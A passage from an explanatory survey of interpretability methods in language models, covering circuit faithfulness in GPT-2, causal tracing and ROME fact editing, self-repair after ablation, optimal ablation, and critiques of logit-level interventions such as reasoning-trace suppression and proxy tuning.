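A low score is still weak evidence about very small circuits, because a method could score below 0.02 even if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than 1% of the connections. A low score also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform the task with a circuit known in advance and scored how well each method ranked the model's connections, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The best method scored 0.81. Patching every connection individually, which did so well on GPT-2, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they add that it measures each connection separately, so it may not predict the effect of changing several together.

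### Sentences with two repeated names

If the model discards repeated names, it should fail on a prompt that repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on sentences like these. The table gives the average logit differences.

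| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does better than the full model on sentences that its supposed algorithm can't solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the faithfulness test, which replaces every route outside the circuit. The original circuit keeps a route through the Duplicate Token heads only for the second "John", because the ordinary sentences had no second "Mary". These heads therefore get no information that "Mary" is also repeated. S-Inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names in the full model, but favours "John" by more than two to one in the circuit. The researchers' choice of which routes to keep had in effect determined which name the circuit suppressed.

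Adding ten connections from the second "Mary" brought the circuit's logit difference down to 1.62, about 77% of the model's. For sentences with three occurrences of "Mary", adding ten more connections gave a difference of 0.97, roughly 78% of the model's. Neither change required new heads. The same 26 heads appear to produce much of the logit difference on all three kinds of sentence, but the original set of connections explains it only on the ordinary ones.

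The circuit's 26 heads are therefore sufficient to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the correct one of the two names, if the MLPs stay intact and the other heads' outputs are replaced with their averages over three-name sentences. This holds for the original 15 templates, in which only the subject's name is repeated. The experiments do not show that these heads are enough to make the model produce a name at all, or that they match the model on each sentence.

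## Recalling facts: restored states, edits and compensation

In the indirect object task, the prompt already contains the answer and the model only has to copy it. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer comes from training, so the weights must hold the fact in some form. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find out where, working mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a restoring patch with random noise as the corruption.

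### Three runs of one prompt

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the ordinary spread of token vectors.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but resets one state, meaning the residual stream at one token after one layer, to its clean value. Everything after it recomputes.

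*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a trace of the Space Needle prompt in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run.

Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The table gives the average probability of the right answer.

| What the researcher restores | Token | Layer | Probability of the right answer |
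|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (noised run) | – | – | 8.5% |
| One residual state | last of the subject | 15 | 15.0% |
| Ten MLP outputs | last of the subject | around 17 | 15.0% |
| Ten attention outputs | last of the prompt | around 32 | 16.5% |
| Final residual state | last of the prompt | last | 27.0% (same as clean run) |

(The main text of the paper puts the gain at layer 15 at 8.7 percentage points, but the probabilities in its appendix, used here, give 6.5.)

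The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising. Meng and colleagues were more interested in the early site, at the last token of the subject. MLPs account for most of the effect there, since restoring ten attention outputs at that token gained only 1.6 points. Restoring a single MLP output did almost nothing, so they restored ten at a time. "Around layer 17" therefore means layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model.

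They also tested which pathway carries the effect, by restoring a state at the last subject token while holding that token's later MLP outputs at their noised values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Doing the same to the attention outputs made no such difference. Early states at this token therefore seem to work through the middle MLPs. This test gives better evidence about the MLPs than restoring a state alone.

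The best state to restore varies considerably between facts, which the averages don't show. Restoring a single state at the last subject token brings the average probability to 19.5% if the researcher picks the best layer for each fact, compared with 15.0% if they use layer 15 throughout. In some prompts, restoring a different token matters most, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

### Rewriting the Space Needle's city

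Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that when the model processes the end of "Space Needle", the middle MLPs detect the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

To test this, they changed the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. An optimiser then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. The edit is

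$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the formula disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible.

After almost all of 7,500 test edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one. The same was true for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best when made at the last subject token in layer 18, close to where the traces peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

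### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Tracing effects and editing success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if, for individual facts, the layer with the largest tracing effect is no better to edit than any other. Hase and colleagues checked 652 individual facts known to GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). Many of the traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually intervene.

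For each fact and layer, they computed the fraction of the lost probability that restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs brought back, taking the best token. They then edited the same layer with ROME and scored the edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{Paris}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{Paris})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{Paris})}$$

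If a fact is stored where tracing locates it, edits should work better at layers with large tracing effects. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME almost always succeeds. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variance that the choice of layer explains probably comes from failures at the last layer. But the result also holds on paraphrased prompts, where scores varied more. There, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect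 raised this only to 30.3%.

Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, and editing the model to give the noised run's answer. The closest match was Fact Forcing, in which the edit has to make the model produce the true answer from a noised subject. They also tried three other editing methods. The tracing effect added 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance for Fact Forcing, and less in every other case.

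### Carrying a fact and storing it

A restored state is sufficient in context, but like the neuron in the Nobel example, it already reflects earlier computation. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 shows that information about the Space Needle is present by then, and any earlier layer could have supplied it. Restoring only MLP outputs narrows down the source, but those outputs also depend on clean inputs from earlier in the model.

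A successful edit has the opposite weakness, because it shows that a layer *can* supply a fact but not that it did so before the edit. When ROME changes the Space Needle's city from "Seattle" to "Paris", its optimiser searches for a vector that will make the model produce "Paris", and it needs only some route from the edited layer to the output. Another layer may have supplied "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what the model accumulates elsewhere ("Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do"), but they did not test this.

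They defend causal tracing by replying that the two methods answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where the model's activations carry a fact while it reads a prompt, and editing is used to find where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. On this view, the traces remain informative, and they did help Meng and colleagues choose the last subject token, where edits work better on average. But the reply also weakens the original argument, because if the questions are different, a successful edit does not confirm a claim about storage either.

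Later work has mostly reproduced the traces without closing this gap. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early site, with a weaker peak, in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The exact layer can change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. Where a fact is stored in the weights doesn't depend on the prompt, so tracing must at least partly measure how the model uses the fact in a particular sentence.

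Model-editing methods still use causal tracing. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a standard recipe in which tracing either identifies the layer to edit or motivates a fixed choice of layer. The fixed choice fits Hase and colleagues' results better. Tracing may also be too coarse for controlling side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods based on causal tracing often changed similar but unrelated facts, and that choosing individual neurons worked better.

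### Reading a component through the unembedding

Restoring and ablating are not the only ways to judge a component's importance. Since each component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can also ask what that output contributes to the logits. Just before the unembedding, the model normalises the final vector $x$, dividing it by a measure of its size, $\sigma$, and multiplying each entry by a learned gain $g$. If $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last token and $w_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, then, leaving aside any constant terms,

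$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_i \frac{(g \odot c_i)\cdot w_t}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Each term in the sum is one component's direct logit attribution. For $t$ = "Seattle", it gives the number of logits that a head or MLP adds to "Seattle" by itself.

The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole residual stream partway through the model. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that this is equivalent to setting the output of every later layer at the last token to zero, so the lens is in effect an intervention. Its output can be misleading if later layers normally translate the state into a different form. Li and Janson also tried a gentler version on GPT-2 XL, which replaces only the later attention outputs with constants and keeps the later MLPs running. From about layer 35, its predictions almost exactly matched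 the model's own, so by then the last token needs hardly any further information from the rest of the prompt.

Direct logit attribution and ablation measure different effects. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, set out the distinction in Pearl's notation. Let $Z$ be a component with ordinary value $z$ and replacement $z'$, let $M$ stand for all the other components, with ordinary values $m$, and let $Y$ be a logit:

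$$\text{total effect} = Y(do(Z = z')) - Y$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(do(Z = z', M = m)) - Y$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(do(Z = z, M = m')) - Y$$

As with the Name Movers, later components may react in the total effect but not in the direct effect. For the indirect effect, $Z$ keeps its ordinary value while the others take the values $m'$ that they have in the ablated run. If the scale $\sigma$ also stays fixed, the logit is a plain sum, and the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. (Meng and colleagues also use the term "indirect effect". In their case the cause is the noise on the subject, and the restored state is what carries its influence.)

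### What later layers do after an ablation

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less harm than its direct effect suggested, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and measuring the direct effect of every later layer.

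Ablating an attention layer made another attention layer, often a couple of layers later, contribute more to the right answer. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which ordinarily lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

This model showed compensation even though its developers had trained it without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the backup heads.

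Very different networks can have a total effect near zero. McGrath and colleagues show this with a small model, $y = x + f$, in which $x$ normally equals the input $u$. If $f = -x$, a later component erases $x$, so the output is 0 whether or not $x$ is present, and $x$ never has any influence. Alternatively, $f$ could be 0 while $x$ is intact and become $u$ when $x$ is missing. The output is then always $u$, though $x$ supplies all of it when present.

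Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same phenomenon outside factual prompts. They ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text from training data, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, it exceeded the original loss, so that removing the head helped the model.

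Heads in the last layer also showed some repair, even when no component came after them. Normalisation is responsible for this. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

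when no other component reacts. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They warn that the figure is only a rough indication, because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to get a usable average.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the MLPs. These neurons typically oppose the head's contribution in an ordinary run and oppose it less once the head is ablated. In one model, the researchers ablated a head just before the final MLP and listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each token. No neuron made the list on more than 16% of tokens, so the repair doesn't seem to come from the same small set of neurons each time.

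### One head, two numbers

Suppose head A, in a late layer, adds 2.0 to the logit of "Seattle" on the Space Needle prompt. The numbers below are invented, but Rushing and Nanda observed each kind of reaction.

| Contribution to the "Seattle" logit | Clean run | Head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| A later MLP that suppresses the leading answer | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
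| Everything else | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Sum at the clean scale | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Actual logit, with $S/S' = 1.04$ in the ablated run | 11.0 | 10.4 |

The direct effect of the ablation is −2.0 and its total effect is −0.6. Self-repair accounts for the difference of 1.4, with 0.6 from the MLP, 0.4 from head B and 0.4 from normalisation.

The direct effect shows that in the ordinary run on this prompt, head A's output adds 2.0 to the logit of "Seattle". We can't use it to predict what would happen without the head. It also doesn't show that head A stores the Space Needle's location, since the head may be copying what the MLPs retrieved at the subject tokens.

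From the total effect, we can predict that replacing head A's output in this way, on this prompt, will cause a loss of 0.6 logits. This doesn't mean that head A contributes little when it is present. Ranking heads by total effect would place it below a head with a direct effect of 0.7 and no repair.

If the MLP suppresses "Seattle" partly in response to head A, it was already cancelling 0.6 of the head's 2.0 in the clean run, so 1.4 is a better estimate of the head's net contribution. Head B's extra 0.4, by contrast, appears only in the ablated run. The researcher would have to ablate both heads to find out how much the model relies on them together.

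### Was the compensation there before the ablation?

Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair probably had no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it is opposition already present in the ordinary run. An ablation compares only two conditions, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal's strength in steps.

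Their task was to judge statements true or false. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict and set these to a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the ordinary value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

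A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the unit opposes the signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. A component that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe models in general. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

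Components also often oppose each other in runs without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's outputs in five of seven model families. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes added some of it back. But GPT-2, which does show self-repair, was one of the two families without this pattern, so correction between adjacent layers can't fully explain self-repair.

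Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair with an exact identity:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. $R$ is the relief from heads that now suppress the answer less, $B$ is the net change in all the other components, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. Ablating the ten strongest name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL on the indirect object task led to a repair of 0.97 logits: 0.32 from reduced suppression ($R$), 0.51 from other components ($B$) and 0.14 from normalisation ($N$). Reduced suppression alone would therefore not account for the repair in this model.

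Gupta and colleagues found that compensation varied with model size. They compared six Pythia models, which share their training data, at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, more than made up for the loss and ended 0.05 logits above its clean value. In the largest, with 12 billion, the output fell by 0.38 logits. If this holds beyond one task, ablations understate components' direct contributions less in large models than in the small ones on which researchers developed these methods.

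Estimates of how much normalisation contributes also differ. It accounts for about 14% of the repair in that GPT-2 XL experiment, according to Gupta and colleagues' figures, and for no more than 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Neither result contradicts Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because that is a share of the head's direct effect on selected tokens. But normalisation now looks like a smaller part of the explanation than it did in 2024.

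### Damage from the ablation itself

Compensation can make a component look less important than it is, and a badly chosen replacement value can make it look more important. Li and Janson distinguish the harm from deletion, which removes information about the prompt that later layers use, from the harm from spoofing, which inserts false information. With spoofing, the model responds as it would to a different prompt or ends up in a state that did not occur in training. A measure of a component's importance should count only the harm from deletion.

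Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output $A(x)$ with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the ordinary output, $M_A(x, a)$ is the output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Setting the component to a constant removes all its information about the particular prompt. Replacing its output with zero, its average output or its output on a random prompt also does this, but none of these can do less damage than $a^*$, the least damaging constant. A random replacement does the average damage of many constants, which can't be lower than the damage of the best one. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

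On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% as much damage as replacing its activations with zeros, 33% as much as replacing them with averages and 18% as much as replacing them with activations from random prompts. The choice of method also affected how Wang and colleagues' circuit compared with circuits found by an automated search. With the other replacement methods, the search found smaller circuits that did 84–85% less damage than theirs, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less.

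Optimal ablation doesn't prevent self-repair, because later components can still react to the constant. Like patching, it also misses any component that gives the same output on all the chosen prompts, because the best constant is then that output.

Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's token vectors with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers had recovered more than 20.2%. Average recovery for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%, so the noise caused some of the small effects spread across the original traces. The sharper traces still show where activations carry the fact, and Li and Janson did not test whether they predict the success of edits any better.

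## Suppressing reasoning traces in the logits

In the experiments so far, researchers changed values inside the network, and the later layers processed those changes. Researchers can also change the logits, which the network outputs after its last layer. This takes little code and often works well, but no later layer processes the change, which limits what the result can show about the network. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) uses such an intervention to support a claim about the late layers of language models.

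### Two adapters and a forbidden tag

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually between a start tag and an end tag. Zou wanted to know why a model might write this reasoning when its instructions forbid it.

The main experiment used Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons in this way, and two adapters. An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's weights, which developers can store separately and combine with others. Zou trained one by continuing pretraining on medical text (PT) and the other by supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers (SFT), then mixed them:

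$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W_{PT} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{SFT}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the model wrote more reasoning markers, even under a system prompt that prohibited them. Zou counted both the tags themselves and phrases such as "Step 1:" and "let's think" as markers. According to Zou, pretraining leaves models with a "trace-associated subspace", a few directions in their activations that lead to written reasoning, which the SFT adapter suppresses and the PT adapter reactivates.

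Zou also reports that merging multiplies the rate of markers by 3 to 15 across eight model families, compared with the SFT adapter alone. But the merged model's rate was measured at $\alpha = 1$, where the SFT adapter has a weight of zero, so the ratio compares the other adapter alone with the SFT adapter alone. The appendix table that Zou cites for this result lists prompts and sampling settings, but no adapters.

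The rise in markers also has a simpler possible explanation. Qwen3 models write reasoning blocks by default. Without any adapter, Qwen3-8B produced markers in 98% or 99% of its responses to a plain prompt. Fine-tuning on direct answers may train the model to skip the block. The block would then return as $\alpha$ rises and the SFT adapter's weight falls. Zou also concedes that the medical training data may itself contain reasoning traces.

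### Differences in the late layers

To find the subspace, Zou compared hidden states under a plain prompt with hidden states under the prohibition. The first measure was centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If $X$ and $Y$ hold a layer's states under the two prompts, with one row per text and every column shifted to have a mean of zero, then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^T X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^T X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^T Y\rVert_F}$$

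where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of states have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale. The score stayed above 0.98 in the early layers and fell markedly in the last 6 to 10.

In the same layers, the first principal component of the differences $X - Y$ explained an unusually large share of their variance, so the states differed mostly along one direction. Zou also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's state whether the response will contain markers. The probes became much more accurate in the mid-to-late layers.

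This evidence is correlational, and much of it should appear in any model that begins its response differently under the two prompts. The late layers hold a nearly finished prediction of the next token, so their states must differ if the model is about to write a tag under one prompt and an answer under the other, even if the decisive computation happened much earlier. The CKA and principal component results also compare prompts, not adapters, so they show where an instruction's effect is visible but not where two adapters conflict.

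### Subtracting a direction from the logits

Zou recognised that correlations were not enough and added an intervention. At every token, it changes the logits $z$ before the model samples from them:

$$z' = z - \gamma\,(u \cdot z)\,u$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector with one entry per vocabulary token, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Zou estimated $u$ as the first principal component of the differences between logits from states in which reasoning was active and logits from states in which it was suppressed.

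The main result comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to reason. Under the strict prohibition, the model broke the required format in over 80% of responses. As $\gamma$ increased to 5, that share fell to under 35%.

Zou writes that the result "causally validates the mechanistic role of the late-layer trace-associated subspace". Zou is rightly more careful in the limitations section, acknowledging that the measures used to locate the subspace "are not direct causal interventions", restricting the causal claims to the emission of traces and the distribution of answers, and leaving interventions in earlier layers to future work. Zou also ran this intervention on released models without the adapters, so it is even weaker evidence about what goes wrong in a merge.

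Suppressing markers had a much smaller effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have no special reasoning training. Zou considers this consistent with their less severe leakage. But Qwen2.5-7B almost never broke the format even without suppression. Llama-3.1-8B broke it in 32–42% of responses but wrote markers in at most 2%, so suppressing them could hardly have helped. In the DeepSeek model, format failures and markers occurred at almost the same rate.

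To address the objection that $u$ might only capture a style of writing, Zou built a second direction without using markers. It came from the difference between correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, with the model allowed to write only its answer. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU, which covers many subjects, and MedQA, which covers medicine.

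| Direction subtracted | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 10$ | $\gamma = 25$ | $\gamma = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correctness | 35.6% | 38.8% | 48.6% | 54.6% |
| MMLU, random | 35.6% | 35.6% | 36.8% | 38.6% |
| MedQA, correctness | 33.2% | 33.0% | 36.4% | 37.2% |
| MedQA, random | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% |

The random control shows that the MMLU gain doesn't come from just any disturbance of this size. (The MedQA gain is small enough to be chance with 500 questions.) But $u$ is the same for every question, so the intervention can only shift the answer letters in fixed proportions. If the model chooses "A" too often, for instance, a shift away from "A" would raise its accuracy without changing its reasoning. This would also fit Zou's observation that the intervention made the model less confident in its preferred option. Comparing accuracy letter by letter would test this explanation.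 Zou does not claim that a single direction governs correctness.

### A vocabulary of three tokens

A small invented example shows what the formula does. Suppose the vocabulary contains only the opening tag, the answer "B" and the word "Sure". With reasoning active the logits are (5, 1, 0), and with reasoning suppressed they are (1, 3, 2). The difference is (4, −2, −2), which after scaling to length 1 gives

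$$u = \frac{(2, -1, -1)}{\sqrt{6}}$$

The largest entry of $u$ belongs to the tag, because the tag distinguished the two conditions. Suppose the model is about to break the prohibition, with logits $z = (4, 2, 0)$. Then $(u \cdot z)\,u = (2, -1, -1)$, and the intervention subtracts $\gamma$ times this vector.

| $\gamma$ | New logits (tag, "B", "Sure") | Component along $u$, relative to the original | Probability of the tag |
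|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 1 | 86.7% |
| 1 | (2, 3, 1) | 0 | 24.5% |
| 2 | (0, 4, 2) | −1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | (−2, 5, 3) | −2 | 0.08% |
| 5 | (−6, 7, 5) | −4 | 0.0002% |

A researcher who finds the direction in which tag-heavy logits differ from other logits, and then subtracts it from the tag-heavy ones, should expect fewer tags whatever caused them, because the subtraction makes the tag less likely almost by construction.

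Zou describes the intervention as a projection that removes the component along $u$, but this is true only at $\gamma = 1$. Because $u$ has length 1,

$$u \cdot z' = (1 - \gamma)\,(u \cdot z)$$

At $\gamma = 5$ the intervention multiplies the component by −4, which reverses it and makes it four times as large. In the correctness experiment, $\gamma = 40$ multiplies it by −39. A fall in failures at these strengths shows that pushing hard in the opposite direction reduces them, which is weaker than showing that the behaviour depends on the original component.

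Reversal can also make the tag more likely. Suppose the model is already about to answer "B", with logits of (0, 4, 2) and a 1.6% chance of writing the tag. The component along $u$ is negative, so at $\gamma = 5$ the intervention makes it strongly positive. The logits become (10, −1, −3), and the model writes the tag almost every time. This presumably didn't happen often in the DeepSeek model, since its failure rate fell.

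The formula can also make two models with identical ordinary behaviour respond very differently to the intervention. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes $u \cdot z$ unless the entries of $u$ sum to zero, as they happen to here. If $u$ were (1, 0, 0), an intervention with $\gamma = 1$ would turn the logits (4, 2, 0) into (0, 2, 0) and leave the tag with a probability of 11%. The logits (14, 12, 10) give the same probabilities before the intervention, but it would reduce the tag's probability to about five in a million.

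### What the logits screen off

Even with a perfectly estimated direction and $\gamma = 1$, the experiment could not support a claim about layers. Let $T$ be any rule for changing the logits. The model then draws its next token from

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(T(z))$$

Hidden states affect this distribution only through the logits $z$. Once we know $z$, knowing more about the layers doesn't help us predict the next token or how an intervention will change it.

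Two models could compute the same logits for every text through different mechanisms. In the first, an attention head in layer 3 responds to the question by writing a signal to start reasoning, which later layers turn into a high logit for the tag. In the second, only an MLP in the last layer raises the tag's logit. Zou's intervention would affect both models identically at every value of $\gamma$, but silencing the head in layer 3 would stop the tag in the first model and have no effect in the second. The logit experiment therefore can't support a claim about late layers, because it can't distinguish a late mechanism from an early one.

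One might reply that $u$ corresponds to a direction in the hidden states, so that removing it from the logits also tests that direction. It does correspond to one. If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\hat x$ is the final vector after normalisation, then $z = W_U \hat x$, and $u$, which comes from differences between such logits, can be written as $W_U v$ for some vector $v$. So

$$z' = W_U\big(\hat x - \gamma\,(u \cdot z)\,v\big)$$

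The intervention is equivalent to changing the final vector after all the layers have run, so, like a direct effect, it involves only the last step to the output.

### The way back through the text

A changed logit can still affect later hidden states, but only through the sampled token, which the model reads at the next step. If the intervention replaces the tag with "B", every later activation comes from a text that contains "B". The unaltered model would compute exactly the same hidden states on that text, so a researcher could produce them by typing "B" instead of changing the logits.

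Changing one token in the reasoning can have a large effect on the probabilities of later tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that inserting a single "wait" into a small DeepSeek model's reasoning made the word about a hundred times as likely at later positions.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single token can improve accuracy. They used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it can only alter the logits. The vector closed more than half of the gap in mathematical accuracy between the base model and a fully trained one. It mainly affected the first token of the response, where it promoted the word "To". When they instead added "To" to the end of each of the base model's prompts, without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's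 gain. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, where the vector promoted "Step".

The logit change in this case mattered mainly because of the text it produced. Similarly, Zou's intervention may have prevented long passages of reasoning by blocking the tag that opens them. That would be a causal effect of the tag, but it would not show why the model was going to write the tag.

### Borrowing logits from smaller models

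Other researchers add to the logits instead of subtracting. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced proxy tuning, which lets developers imitate the fine-tuning of a large model by fine-tuning only a small one. At each token, they compute

$$\tilde z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, base}})$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the main experiments. The bracket captures how tuning changed the small model's preferences for the next token, given the text so far. Using Llama 2 models, they transferred the changes from a 7-billion-parameter chat model to the 70-billion-parameter base model. On average over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and its own chat version.

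*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to reasoning, using small models trained by reinforcement learning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to guide a model with 32 billion, a method called ThinkLogit. The table also gives the score of the small tuned model alone, which matters for interpreting the results.

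| Method and test | Large base model | Small tuned model | Combination | Large trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tuning, following instructions (70B with 7B) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Proxy tuning, school mathematics (70B with 7B) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| RAST, competition mathematics (32B with 14B) | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| ThinkLogit, average of six benchmarks (32B with 1.5B) | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

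In the RAST result, the combination scores only 2.5 points more than the 14-billion-parameter model does alone (78.2). This small gain weakens the case for Ouyang and colleagues' interpretation that the 32-billion-parameter base model could already reason and needed only a small adjustment. They also report that the base model's first choice matched over 95% of the tokens written by its trained counterpart. ThinkLogit gives better evidence that the large model contributes, because the combination beats both of its parts by a wide margin, though it closes only 30% of the gap to the fully trained model.

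The formula doesn't settle which model is doing the reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that the terms can be grouped differently, as
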